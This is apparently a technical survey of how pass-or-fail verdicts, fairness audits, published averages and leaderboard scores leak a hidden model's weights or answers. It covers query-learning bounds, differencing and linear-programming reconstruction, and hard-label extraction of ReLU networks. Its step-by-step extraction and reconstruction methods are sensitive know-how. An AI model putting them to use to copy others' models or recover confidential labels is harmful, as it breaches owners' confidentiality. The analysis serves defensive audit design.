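| Approvals in each group, batch by batch | about 550 |
| Calibration counts, batch by batch | about 4,300 |

Five parameters of 32 bits each can't reveal more than 160 bits, and some of the published information may concern the applicants instead of the model. But a ceiling above 160 bits gives the bank no assurance. Whether a rival could work out the parameters would depend on what it knew about the applicants, whose records are public in the demonstration.

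Uddin and colleagues recognise that publishing a metric's value would reveal more than one bit, and they suggest adding noise if a future version does so. Yet their sample report to a supervisor already gives the approval gap as 0.06243 and marks it as failing an illustrative limit of 0.05. A bank could reveal only one bit by keeping the batch counts hidden and adding a final proof of whether their total passes.

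### A trillion weights

By the same arithmetic, the owner of a very large model looks much safer. A trillion weights of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A rival that considers every setting equally likely needs at least that many verdicts to be sure of finding the exact weights. At one verdict a second, that would take about 500,000 years. If the rival accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing right, the minimum would fall by only about ten verdicts. Speed matters more, since an owner that somehow gave a million verdicts a second would reach the total in about six months.

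Small models get much less protection. Jagielski and colleagues reconstructed a network of 12,500 parameters, which holds 400,000 bits at 32 bits per parameter. At one verdict a second, a rival could collect that many bits in under five days. This assumes that every question reveals a full bit, and a rival may not be able to find such questions.

The estimate of 500,000 years assumes that the rival knows nothing about the weights beforehand, which is rarely true. If it knows that the owner chose one of 1,000 public models, ten verdicts can be enough to identify which one, however many weights the models have. If the owner adapted a known public model by adding ten million new 16-bit numbers, the rival only has to find those numbers. They hold 1.6 × 10^8 bits, which would take about five years to collect at one verdict a second. A rival of the bank in the demonstration could download the same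 public mortgage records, fit its own logistic regression, and use its questions only to correct the remaining differences between its model and the bank's.

The estimate also counts different weights as different models even when they behave identically. The lender's 40 bits of weights produce at most 7,581 patterns of decisions, or just under 13 bits. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that the most any strategy can reveal depends only on which secrets the available questions can tell apart. A rival that can ask only about applicants will therefore never learn more than those 13 bits, even if it asks about all 32 applicants.

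The simplest redundancy in a large neural network is the order of the units within each layer, and ignoring it saves the rival few bits. A network with 100 layers of 100,000 units, each connected to every unit in the next layer, has about a trillion weights. The units in a layer can be reordered in 100,000! ways without changing the outputs, so specifying their order takes about 1.5 million bits per layer. Ignoring the order in every layer therefore saves about 150 million bits, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the total number of bits. The rival saves far more by also ignoring small differences in behaviour.

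How much more the rival needs depends on its goal. If rounding every weight to 4 bits gave a good enough copy, the rival would need a quarter as many bits as it would for 16-bit weights. If a model with a billion 4-bit weights could imitate the original well enough, 4 × 10^9 bits would specify the imitation. That is about 127 years of verdicts at one a second. A rival that only wants to know how the owner would decide 1,000 yes-or-no questions needs at most 1,000 bits, no matter how large the model is. If the owner will answer those questions directly, at one a second, the rival will have all the answers in about 17 minutes.

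## How the choice of questions sets the number needed

A rival that is 40 bits short of knowing a model needs about 40 verdicts in the best case and about a trillion in the worst. Each verdict reveals at most one bit, which sets the best case but not the worst. To need only about 40 verdicts, the rival must ask questions that each split the remaining candidates in half. Whether such questions exist depends on what the owner will answer and what kinds of model the owner might have.

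### An owner that answers anything

If a lender answers questions about the binary digits of its weights, a rival can learn all the weights from forty verdicts, as the scoring example showed. The rival can write the questions in advance because none depends on an earlier answer.

The same method works for behaviour. The rival assigns a number to each of the 7,581 possible patterns of decisions, then asks for each binary digit of the lender's number, which takes 13 questions. In general, an owner that answers any yes-or-no question reveals which of N candidates is its own in log2(N) verdicts, rounded up.

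An owner would probably refuse to discuss binary digits but might verify a claim that sounds like an ordinary one about the model, such as "an applicant with only the first fact scores at least 128". Learning whether that claim is true reveals the first binary digit of the first weight.

A rival can also work out the value of a metric by changing the threshold in a claim. The lender approves 14 of the 32 possible applicants. Suppose the rival asks whether it approves at least 16 (no), 8 (yes), 12 (yes), 14 (yes) and 15 (no). These five verdicts give the exact number. This method is called bisection, and each verdict halves the range in which the metric can lie. The bank in the previous section could keep its approval gap hidden by revealing only a pass or a fail, but a supervisor that can choose any limit can find the gap to five decimal places in 17 verdicts.

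If the rival may also choose the test set, it can submit a set of one applicant. The answer to "Is the approval rate on this set at least 50%?" then shows whether the model approves that applicant.

### Restricted menus

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes six types of question a learner might ask about an unknown set. For the lender, that set is the applicants it approves.

| Type of query | What the rival asks the lender |
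|---|---|
| Membership | Do you approve this applicant? |
| Equivalence | Do you approve exactly the people on this list? |
| Subset | Do you approve everyone on this list? |
| Superset | Is everyone you approve on this list? |
| Disjointness | Do you refuse everyone on this list? |
| Exhaustiveness | Do you approve everyone who is not on this list? |

In the full version of the last five, a "no" comes with a counterexample, such as an applicant on the list whom the lender refuses. Angluin also considered restricted versions that return only a yes or no, which this report calls a verdict.

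The trillion questions come from the case of a lock that opens for exactly one code of 40 binary digits. There are 2^40 possible codes, so the rival starts with 40 bits of uncertainty, as it did with the lender. If it can only try codes, it may need 2^40 − 1 attempts. Angluin proves this by imagining an opponent that has not yet settled on a code and answers "no" as long as another code remains possible, so each answer rules out at most one code. Equivalence, subset and disjointness queries don't help if every list the rival asks about must itself be a possible answer, which here means a list of one code. But the rival needs only 40 questions if it can use superset queries with longer lists, such as asking whether the code is among those that begin with 0.

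This difficulty also depends on wanting an exact copy. A lock that never opens agrees with the real one on all but one of a trillion codes, so a rival who only needs a copy that agrees on most codes can use that lock without asking any questions. Angluin showed that the number of random examples needed for an approximate copy grows only in proportion to the length of the code, even if some codes come up much more often than others.

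Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In the halving strategy that Angluin describes, the rival builds a model that decides each case by a majority vote of the remaining candidates, and asks whether this is the owner's model. If it isn't, the owner returns a case that the majority got wrong, which eliminates at least half of the candidates. For the lender's 7,581 patterns, this takes at most 12 questions. Twelve yes-or-no answers without counterexamples wouldn't be enough, because they can distinguish only 4,096 candidates.

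The gap is much wider for a lender that looks at 40 facts and approves people who meet a fixed list of conditions, each requiring one fact to be present or absent. The rival starts with a copy that imposes all 80 possible conditions and therefore approves nobody. Each counterexample is someone the lender approves but the copy rejects, so the rival deletes every condition that person fails. By Angluin's bound, it finishes within 81 equivalence queries. If the answers are only yes or no, without counterexamples, the rival may need 2^40 − 1 queries, even if it can also ask membership and subset queries. This is because a lender whose list covers all 40 facts approves only one combination of them, just as the lock opens to only one combination.

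Withholding counterexamples protects the owner only if the rival can't find them itself. Suppose the lender says that it does not approve everyone on a list of 1,024 people. The rival can ask about the first half of the list, then keep halving whichever part contains a refusal. After ten more verdicts, it has found a refused applicant. In *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning*, Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues (1996) proved that questions of this kind, subset and superset queries without counterexamples, are enough to learn any circuit exactly, in an expected time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

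A neural network running on a computer is a circuit in this sense, and "do you approve everyone in this group?" sounds like a reasonable audit question. The lender can check all 32 applicants, but the owner of a large network usually can't feasibly check a claim about every possible input, so it couldn't answer many of these questions truthfully.

*Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities* (Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues) gives a general test that covers all six types of query, with or without counterexamples. A polynomial number of questions is enough exactly when, for every group of two or more candidates, some permitted question is certain to eliminate a reasonable share of the group, whatever the answer. If that share is always at least half, learning 40 bits takes at most 40 questions. If it is at least a tenth, the maximum is about 260, and if it is at least a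 hundredth, about 2,700. The condition has to hold for every group because a rival may halve the candidates several times and then be left with some that it can only eliminate one by one.

### What makes a model hard to pin down

If the rival can only ask for decisions on individual cases, the number of questions it needs depends on how the candidates differ from one another. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight measures of this. Perhaps the most intuitive is the teaching dimension, the number of labelled examples that a helpful teacher who knows the hidden model would need, in the worst case, to single it out.

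Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches some cutoff, with 1,023 possible scores and 1,024 possible cutoffs (including one that nobody reaches). A teacher who knows the cutoff needs at most two examples to show what it is, the highest score that the lender refuses and the lowest that it approves. A rival that doesn't know the cutoff can find it by bisection in ten questions. The rival can never need fewer questions than the teacher needs examples, because the answers it gets must also single out the model.

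A rival can need far more questions than a teacher needs examples. A teacher can identify the lock with one example, the code that opens it, but a rival trying codes may see only refusals for a long time. Hegedüs therefore extended the measure to include patterns of answers that no candidate would give, such as a refusal for every code. If codes have four binary digits, a rival that sees only refusals has to try 15 of the 16 codes before one candidate remains, so the extended teaching dimension is 15. Hayashi and colleagues report that Hegedüs proved a polynomial number of individual questions is enough exactly when the extended teaching dimension is polynomial.

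Ajarra and Basu show that a form of halving needs at most about 1 + X × ln(N) questions for N candidates, where X is the extended teaching dimension. For the cutoff lender, X = 2 and N = 1,024, so the bound is about 15 questions, not far above the ten that bisection needs.

The star number measures how many separate cases a rival may have to check. It is the size of the largest set of cases in which, for each case, some model differs from a single central model on that case and no other in the set. The cutoff lender has a star number of 2, because moving the cutoff slightly changes the decision for either the score just below it or the score just above it.

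A lender that draws a straight line through a chart of income and debt has no finite star number. Suppose 1,000 applicants lie on a circle in this chart. One line leaves them all on the approved side, and for each applicant, another line cuts off only that person. A rival that has seen 999 approvals still can't tell whether the last applicant would be refused. But the hard part is mostly finding the first refusal. Once the rival knows one refused and one approved applicant, it can find both ends of the refused stretch by bisection in about 20 questions. A large star number therefore protects models with rare exceptions much better than models that divide people fairly evenly.

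### Learning with a one-bit helper

Halving also requires the rival to keep track of the candidates, and Angluin notes that listing them explicitly is infeasible for most kinds of model. Daskalakis and Golowich studied a learner that avoids such a list by using a helper that returns only whether any model in the class fits a given set of labels.

To predict the label of a new case, the learner asks whether any model fits its labelled examples with the new case labelled "yes", and then with it labelled "no". If only one label fits, the learner predicts that label. If both fit, it starts from each of the two labellings and flips labels at random, asking after every flip whether some model still fits. It favours the label whose random walk tends to last longer. Such a prediction is only somewhat better than chance, so the learner combines many of them through boosting, a standard way of turning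 weak predictors into an accurate one.

With this method, the number of examples grows as the cube of the VC dimension, whereas it would grow only in proportion to the VC dimension if the helper returned a model that fits. For a linear classifier with ten features, which has a VC dimension of 11, that means 1,331 rather than 11, ignoring constants and logarithms. Daskalakis and Golowich don't know whether the larger number is necessary. They extend the method to models with more than two labels, but also prove that for some classes with unlimited labels, no finite number of calls is enough, even to a helper that returns a fitting model.

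The helper answers questions only about the class, so a rival could run one on its own computers. An owner therefore shouldn't rely on the large number of candidates to make its answers unusable.

### When the cheapest audit is an extraction

A fairness auditor can face the same choice of questions as a rival. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies an auditor that wants to measure the difference in approval rates between two groups and can ask for decisions on individual applicants. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses and how applicants' features are distributed.

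Asking about random applicants from each group takes on the order of 1/ε² questions for an error of at most ε. For linear classifiers and normally distributed features, Yan and Zhang instead have the auditor vary one feature at a time and use bisection to find where the decision changes. The auditor can then calculate from these points how far the decision boundary lies from the centre of a group, and so what share of the group the company approves.

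With ten features and an error of 0.01, estimating one group's approval rate takes about 250 questions by the paper's formula, compared with about 10,000 by random sampling. With an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 190, and random sampling needs fewer, around 100. The paper also proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that asks about individuals can use fewer questions than the better of these two.

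The crossing points also determine the model's decision boundary, except for features that have little effect, so the efficient audit extracts the model. Random sampling at high precision protects the model only slightly better, because 10,000 labelled applicants are plenty for fitting a linear model with eleven parameters. A single pass-or-fail verdict on the gap would reveal far less.

Yan and Zhang also consider a company that changes its model after the audit but keeps every answer it gave. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would remain accurate for any such replacement. Such an audit can require many more questions. In one of their examples, one group has a single applicant, whom the company always refuses, and the other has n applicants, whom it may accept or refuse as it likes. About 24 random questions are enough to estimate the gap within 0.25 with 90% confidence,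 whatever n is, but a manipulation-proof audit has to ask about at least half of the n applicants. The extra questions are unnecessary if the company commits to a model and later proves that its decisions come from that model.

### Comparing one person from each group

Ajarra and Basu try to get the fairness estimate without exposing individual decisions, by telling the auditor only the difference between the decisions for one applicant from each group. If h is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the average of these differences is the approval gap:

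average of [h(X1) − h(X2)] = (approval rate in group 1) − (approval rate in group 2)

This holds however the auditor pairs the applicants, so the pairing can be fixed before the audit. Pairs then arrive at random from that arrangement. The auditor keeps a set of candidate comparison functions and skips any pair on which they all agree. At the end, the auditor picks a function still consistent with the answers and uses it to estimate the gap and show which kinds of applicant it is largest for.

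The answers hide less than they may seem to, since 1 and −1 disclose both decisions and only a 0 leaves any doubt. Suppose the rival considers every decision a fair coin toss, independent of the others:

| What the rival asks for | Decisions disclosed, on average | Bits revealed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant's decision | 1 | 1 |
| The difference between two decisions | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both decisions separately | 2 | 2 |

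Each comparison reveals more than an ordinary query, but a quarter fewer bits than asking for both decisions. This reduction shrinks with more groups, because the auditor then submits one applicant from each group and receives all the pairwise differences, which determine every decision unless all the decisions are the same. With four groups, the answer reveals 3.875 of the 4 bits.

The protection also depends on the fixed pairing. If a rival could choose the pairs, it could compare everyone with a person whose decision it already knew. Suppose the lender's two groups are applicants with and without the fifth fact. The rival first compares an applicant with no facts, whom the lender must refuse, with one who has only the fifth. The answer is 0, so the lender refuses both. The rival can then learn any other applicant's decision by comparing that applicant with the refused person from the opposite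 group. Ajarra and Basu point out that, with unrestricted pairs, the comparisons can contain an exact copy of the original class of models.

The bounds on the number of comparisons depend on the star number s of the comparison functions and on D, a version of the VC dimension for functions with more than two possible answers. If s and D are both 3, and the auditor may mispredict 1% of pairs with a 5% chance of failure, the formulas give about 740 pairs without skipping and about 40 with it, ignoring constant factors. These bounds are for learning the whole comparison function. Estimating the gap requires less than that, and the learned function would already be a partial copy of the model.

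Some of the surrounding theory is unreliable. Ajarra and Basu prove that s is never smaller than D, but they state that it is never larger. They also say the auditor can learn the comparison function only if s is finite, although their bound for random pairs doesn't require this.

A more serious error affects their claim that comparisons can be strictly easier to learn than the model. Their example uses classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line through the origin, and pairs each applicant with one a quarter-turn away. They take the star number for individual decisions to be infinite and prove that it is 3 for comparisons. The infinite value is right for lines that can lie anywhere, as with the circle of applicants above. But a line through the origin can only rotate, so the only applicants whose decisions can change without changing any others are the first ones it passes in each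 direction. The star number for individual decisions is therefore 2 (leaving aside applicants exactly on the line), and the example shows no advantage for comparisons. The example wouldn't protect the owner anyway, since its comparison function determines the line completely.

Ajarra and Basu also argue that recovering the model from comparisons is NP-hard, which means that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their proof covers only the narrower task of deciding whether some set of at most B comparisons, chosen from a given list, can tell all the listed candidates apart. A rival doesn't need the smallest set that does this, and can instead repeatedly choose the comparison that separates the most pairs of candidates not yet separated. By a standard result, this never takes more than about 14 times the minimum number of comparisons for 1,000 candidates,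 and it often takes far fewer. Yan and Zhang similarly proved that their optimal series of questions was intractable to compute, then gave an efficient method that comes within logarithmic factors of it.

The experiments used data on criminal reoffending, credit and students. With 1,000 queries, the comparison audit usually estimated the gap more accurately than audits that reconstructed the model or sampled individual decisions. Reconstruction could have almost no error when it found the right model among its candidates. In the comparison with Yan and Zhang's method on the reoffending data, the errors were about 0.00002 and 0.00005, a difference that would hardly matter to a regulator.

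The evidence on confidentiality is weaker. Ajarra and Basu define leakage in bits, as above, but the chart that shows much lower leakage for their method plots the number of individual decisions disclosed. An answer of 0 adds nothing to that count, although in the coin-toss case it eliminates half of the candidates. The experiments therefore support the claim that comparisons disclose fewer individual decisions, but they don't show how many bits the method saves.

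In a final set of tests, the owner lied to hide unfairness, and the auditor countered by asking about many similar pairs and taking the most common answer. When the owner tried to falsify 40% of answers, the comparison audit's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the reconstruction audit's rose from 0 to 0.074. But at that rate of lying, the published formula requires at least 377 similar pairs for each answer, and the paper's pools contain only 256, so these tests can't have followed the stated procedure. The repetition would also give a rival many more answers to work with. If the owner has to prove each answer about a committed model, it can't lie in this way and the auditor doesn't need the extra questions.

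## Reconstruction from scores and averages

An owner that refuses to reveal its model's answers on individual cases may still publish averages, such as the model's accuracy on a test set. A rival that collects enough averages over overlapping sets can work out every answer by comparing them, even though a single average over 1,000 cases seems to reveal little about any one case.

### Subtracting one average from another

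Suppose a model gets 873 of 1,000 test items right. The rival asks for this accuracy and then for the accuracy on the same items without the last one. If the second figure is 87.29%, the model got 872 of the 999 right, so it was right on the missing item. If the figure is 87.39%, the model was wrong on that item. When there are only two possible labels, the rival can then work out the model's answer, because it knows the item's true label. With ten possible labels, a wrong answer would leave nine possibilities. A rule against small test sets doesn't prevent this method, called differencing, because both sets are large.

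Differencing also works on fairness scores. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) shows how a company's developers, who may not know anyone's race or sex, can work it out. The developers can send models to a compliance team, which tells them the gap in approval rates between two groups. They send two models that make the same decisions except that the second approves one more person. If 800 of the 1,000 people tested belong to the group with the higher approval rate, the gap rises by 1/800 if this person is one of them and falls by 1/200 otherwise. The two models are almost equally accurate, so neither looks suspicious. A rival that knows people's groups but not a model's decisions can use the same arithmetic to find the decisions.

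The rival doesn't have to single anyone out. Suppose it learns how many items the model got right in each group of three from a set of four:

- items 1, 2 and 3: two right
- items 1, 2 and 4: two right
- items 1, 3 and 4: one right
- items 2, 3 and 4: one right

The counts add up to six. Each item appears in three of them, so the model got two items right. The first count includes both, so item 4 must be wrong, and item 3 must be wrong because the second count also includes both. In general, each average gives one linear equation in the hidden answers, and n independent equations determine n answers.

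Fewer counts can be enough, because each unknown is either right or wrong. A count over 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values and reveals at most about 10 bits, so the rival needs at least 101 counts to be sure of all the answers. Mathematicians have studied this as the puzzle of finding counterfeit coins with a spring scale. According to *Graph Connectivity and Single Element Recovery via Linear and OR Queries* (2020), about 2n/log2(n) weighings are enough for a large number of coins n, even if all are chosen in advance. For 1,000 items, that is about 200.

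An accurate model is easier still to reconstruct, because the rival only has to find its few mistakes. Jayram, Pal and Arya (2011), in *Recovery of a Sparse Integer Solution to an Underdetermined System*, experimented with exact sums of randomly weighted items. They conjectured that an efficient method can find k mistakes among n items from about n × h(k/n)/2 sums, where h is the entropy formula used above for the average information in a verdict. For 50 mistakes among 1,000 items, that is about 143 sums.

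With unlimited precision, a single score can reveal every hidden label. Contests often score predicted probabilities by log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five hidden labels, each 0 or 1. The contestant predicts 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12, which are p/(1 + p) for the first five primes. The contestant can then convert the score into the product of the primes whose labels are 1. If the product is 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth labels are 1.

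A rival who can choose how much each test item counts could work out from the total score which of a model's hidden answers are right. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, a total of 11 can only mean that the model got the first, second and fourth items right. But the total for 1,000 items would need 1,000 binary digits. Aggarwal and colleagues give a formula for how many labels a score of limited precision can reveal, but it can't be right at high precision. It allows about 3,000 labels for a 64-bit score, which has only enough possible values to identify 64.

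### How much error prevents reconstruction

An owner could try to protect its model's answers by adding small errors to the averages. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied how large these errors must be. They modelled a database as n secret bits, which could equally be a model's hidden answers on n test items. Each question picks a subset of the bits, and the reply is the number of ones in that subset, with some error.

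*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two main results. In the first, the rival asks how many ones are in every possible subset, and each reply is off by at most E. The rival then picks any string of bits whose counts are all within E of the replies. This string can be wrong in at most 4E places. If it were wrong in more, more than 2E of the errors would be of one kind, such as a one where the truth is zero. The string's count for exactly those places would then differ from the true count by more than 2E, so the two counts couldn't both be within E of the reply. With 1,000 items and replies off by up to 50, the rival gets at least 800 answers right, but the attack is impractical because it needs 2^1000 questions.

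The second attack needs only some multiple of n random subsets and uses linear programming, a fast method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear constraints. The number of wrong answers is at most proportional to E^2, so halving E, the error in the replies, cuts this limit to a quarter. The attack works if E is well below √n. For 1,000 items, √n is about 32, or 3.2 percentage points of accuracy.

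Errors of about √n can prevent reconstruction without protecting privacy, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. Suppose the owner computes every average from one secret, random half of the test items. Its replies are typically off by about √n, and the rival can only guess the answers in the other half, so it gets at best about three-quarters of all the answers right if they are otherwise unpredictable. However, the replies may still reveal every answer in the half the owner used.

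The owner also can't rely on occasional large errors to prevent reconstruction. Cohen and colleagues report that efficient reconstruction still works if about three-quarters of the replies are accurate and the rest are arbitrarily wrong.

Reconstruction also depends on how the chosen subsets overlap. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that many different databases may fit the same published statistics. This applies to the bank's approval counts in the earlier example because its batches don't overlap. A count of 150 approvals among 831 applicants doesn't identify any of the 150. But ordinary questions can overlap enough to make reconstruction possible. Cohen and colleagues mention counts of people who share several traits, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth. A request for a model's accuracy on each combination of age, region and income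 has the same form.

### AuditLock

Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how many averages such an attack takes in *AuditLock*. They were designing audits for statistical offices that want to release a synthetic version of a confidential file. An office tests the synthetic data on a protected sample of real records and shows an analyst only the average results. In their attack, the analyst knows which n records are in the sample and tries to recover their hidden yes-or-no labels.

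For each question, the analyst gives every record a random sign, +1 or −1. If x_i is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, the office returns

y = (s_1 × x_1 + s_2 × x_2 + ... + s_n × x_n) / n

To apply this to a hidden model, let x_i be the model's answer on test item i and let the signs be a made-up answer key. The model's accuracy against this key is (1 + y)/2, so a rival that may submit its own keys can ask these questions. If the owner insists on the true labels, the rival can ask for the accuracy on random subsets and on the whole set. The hidden answers must stay the same throughout, so retraining the model or randomising its answers would disrupt the attack. A commitment helps the rival by guaranteeing that every average concerns the same model, and a zero-knowledge proof helps by guaranteeing that each average is exact.

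Opoku and Banahene first tried least squares, the standard way of fitting linear equations. With 400 records, 40 questions recovered 64% of the labels on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and 200 questions recovered 84%. At 360 questions half of the runs recovered every label, and at 400 all of them did.

Least squares does not use the constraint that each x_i lies between −1 and 1. Opoku and Banahene added this constraint, used linear programming, and needed far fewer questions. They tested samples of 200, 400 and 800 records, with 20 runs for each setting. With 0.55n questions, at least 90% of runs recovered every label, and with 0.6n, every run did. For 400 records, that is 220 to 240 questions.

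A better method might need far fewer than 220 questions. An exact reply about 400 unpredictable labels reveals about 5.4 bits on average, so counting bits rules out reliable reconstruction only with fewer than about 75 questions.

They then made the replies less precise. The following table converts their settings into accuracy on 400 items:

| How the owner reports accuracy | Questions needed to recover all 400 answers |
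|---|---|
| Exactly | 220 to 240 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.75 percentage points | about 280 |
| Rounded to steps of 2.5 percentage points | at most 1 run in 20 succeeded, with up to 480 questions |
| With random noise of about 0.75 percentage points | at most 1 run in 20 succeeded, with up to 480 questions |

The last two rows are similar because rounding to steps of 2.5 points causes errors of about 0.7 points, nearly the same as the noise. But these rows count only attempts that recover every answer, and most of the answers may be enough for a rival. By the usual formula for least-squares error, a rival who asks 480 questions with this noise would still recover about 93% of the answers. With 800 questions, the rival would recover all 400 answers in most attempts, if the noise is fresh each time and so averages out.

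Opoku and Banahene conclude that an audit's safety depends on the number of answers multiplied by their precision. They recommend treating an audit sample as used up after about n/2 adaptive questions at full precision. This limit is probably too generous for hidden models, since the weaker method recovered 84% of the answers from 200 questions answered exactly about 400 items. The owner can allow more questions by adding noise, but only if the noise increases with the number of answers.

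Recovering these answers gives the rival the same information as asking about the n items one by one, which the owner had refused to allow, but it doesn't give the rival the model itself. For the lender with 32 possible applicants, the answers would describe the model's entire behaviour. For a larger model, they are examples from which the rival can train a copy.

### Contest leaderboards

Machine learning contests have the same problem. The organiser hides the n test labels, and contestants submit predictions and see their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The contestant submits k random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on each item. Each of these lists is only slightly better than chance, but the combined list beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n).

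They simulated this with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The contestant's public score rose well above 50%, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50% because the public score gave it information about only the first 4,000. By a standard estimate, 500 submissions would recover about 58% of the 4,000 labels, and 4,000 submissions would recover about 71%. Linear programming would be faster, recovering all 4,000 labels from about 2,400 exact scores if the AuditLock ratio holds at this size.

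Kaggle, which runs many such contests, rounded its scores to five decimal places and limited how often people could submit. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works even if scores are off by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here. Their alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

This greatly reduces how much the scores can reveal. With a margin of one percentage point, there can be only about 100 improvements, and their timing and the new scores determine the whole series of replies. Blum and Hardt's formula limits the total to about 1,900 bits for 1,000 submissions and 2,900 bits for a million. Ordinary scores rounded to whole percentages could reveal up to 6,700 bits and 6.7 million bits, respectively. In practice, a contestant who submits random lists gets far fewer than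 100 improvements, since each one makes the next harder.

The Ladder also seems to do little harm to honest contestants. Blum and Hardt rescored the 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest, using a version that sets the margin by a significance test, and the top ten barely changed, though that contest had little overfitting to begin with.

An owner could use the same rule when a verifier needs to know only whether the model has improved on its best result. But the limit applies to each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that its guarantee of a given accuracy requires a test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. An owner that can't tell who holds each account would have to apply one Ladder to all accounts together.

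### When the answer is only pass or fail

A verdict on whether a score meets a threshold, such as "accuracy is at least 90%", reveals at most one bit. Recovering 1,000 unpredictable answers therefore takes at least 1,000 verdicts, whereas linear programming can recover them from about 550 to 600 exact averages. The majority vote works unchanged with a 50% threshold, because it uses only whether each score reached 50%.

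A rival that chooses the test items can get close to the minimum of one verdict per answer. Suppose it has one set of 1,000 items that passes the 90% threshold and another that fails. If it replaces the items in the passing set one at a time with items from the failing set, a single replacement must turn the pass into a fail, and the rival can find it by bisection in about ten verdicts. The 999 items that stayed the same must include exactly 899 correct answers. The rival can now put any new item in the last place, and the set will pass only if the model gets that item right. The owner sees requests for accuracy on 1,000 items, but each request reveals one answer. The rival couldn't do this if the owner had fixed the test set in advance.

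The owner can also limit the number of fails. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes SparseValidate, a procedure that returns one bit per check and stops answering after a set number of fails. Its purpose is to keep analysts from overfitting to a test set, but it also limits leakage because it reduces the number of possible series of verdicts. If the owner allows 1,000 checks and stops at the fifth fail, there are about 8.3 × 10^12 possible series, so the verdicts can reveal at most 43 bits instead of 1,000. The rival in the last example would probably use up most of its fails during the bisection. If it instead found the tipping point by trying one replacement at a time, it would use only one fail, leaving four for testing individual items. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it could expect to test about 40 items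 before the owner stopped answering.

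## What it has taken to extract neural networks

Researchers can now rebuild small neural networks almost exactly using only the labels the networks return. These attacks need tens of thousands of times more queries than the counting argument requires, and the largest trained network anyone has fully rebuilt this way seems to have about 14,000 parameters. Language models are far too large for such methods, but rivals still copy their abilities by collecting millions of long answers.

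### How bends reveal the weights

A rectified linear unit is off, and outputs zero, until its total input becomes positive. In a network of such units, the scores therefore change linearly with the input as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the slope changes, and a rival that sees the scores can find where this happens.

Suppose one unit computes max(0, 2x + y − 4) from two inputs, and the network multiplies the result by 3. The rival holds y at 0 and raises x. The score stays flat until x = 2, then rises by 6 for each increase of 1 in x. If the rival holds x at 0 and raises y instead, the score starts rising at y = 4. The unit therefore switches on along the line through (2, 0) and (0, 4), which is 2x + y = 4. This gives the rival the ratios between the weights and the constant. Their overall scale remains unknown, but it doesn't affect the scores.

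In a deeper network, the first layer bends the boundaries where second-layer units switch, so they look crooked from the input. Once the rival knows the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs for any input and treat them as the second layer's inputs. The boundaries are flat with respect to those inputs, so the rival can repeat the method layer by layer.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) compares such a network with a block cipher, a common type of encryption that also alternates linear and nonlinear steps. Cipher designers ensure that even the smallest change to the input affects many nonlinear steps. In a network of rectified linear units, a small enough change usually affects none, so the rival can measure one linear piece at a time.

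A bend doesn't reveal on which side of it the unit is active, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ by z, which has no bend, and other units in the network could be supplying that difference. A layer of 64 units has 2^64 possible combinations of active sides, too many to try one by one.

### From scores to labels

*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) traces this line of work back to Lowd and Meek, who studied how to reverse engineer simple linear and yes-or-no classifiers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated extraction as codebreaking. From scores alone, they recovered the weights of networks with several hidden layers using a polynomial number of queries, but finding which side of its boundary each neuron is active on took exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time in 2024.

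A hard label gives only the chosen class, without the scores. The rival can no longer measure slopes, but it can find the decision boundary, where two classes tie, by bisecting between two inputs that get different labels. The boundary is also made of flat pieces, and it can bend only where a unit switches.

With three inputs, the boundary resembles a sheet of paper with straight creases. A first-layer unit switches on or off across a flat plane, and every crease it makes lies in that plane. Two different creases from the same unit therefore determine the plane, and so the unit's weights up to a common factor. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves that two creases are also enough with more inputs, if they run in different directions.

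Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues used this idea to build a full attack, which they presented at Eurocrypt 2025. The attacker finds a point on the boundary and measures which way the boundary faces there, using a separate bisection for each input coordinate. The attacker then moves along the boundary in a straight line. When the line leaves the boundary, the attacker has passed a crease and measures the direction again on the far side. After collecting many creases, the attacker tests which ones lie on the same plane, groups them by unit and calculates the weights.

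To find which side of a crease a unit is active on, the attacker moves away from the crease in both directions. A unit passes on changes only while it is active, so a unit in a later layer tends to switch sooner on that side. This doesn't always happen, so the attacker repeats the test at many creases and takes a vote. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this method needs about 100 votes per unit in the first layer and about 1,000 in later layers.

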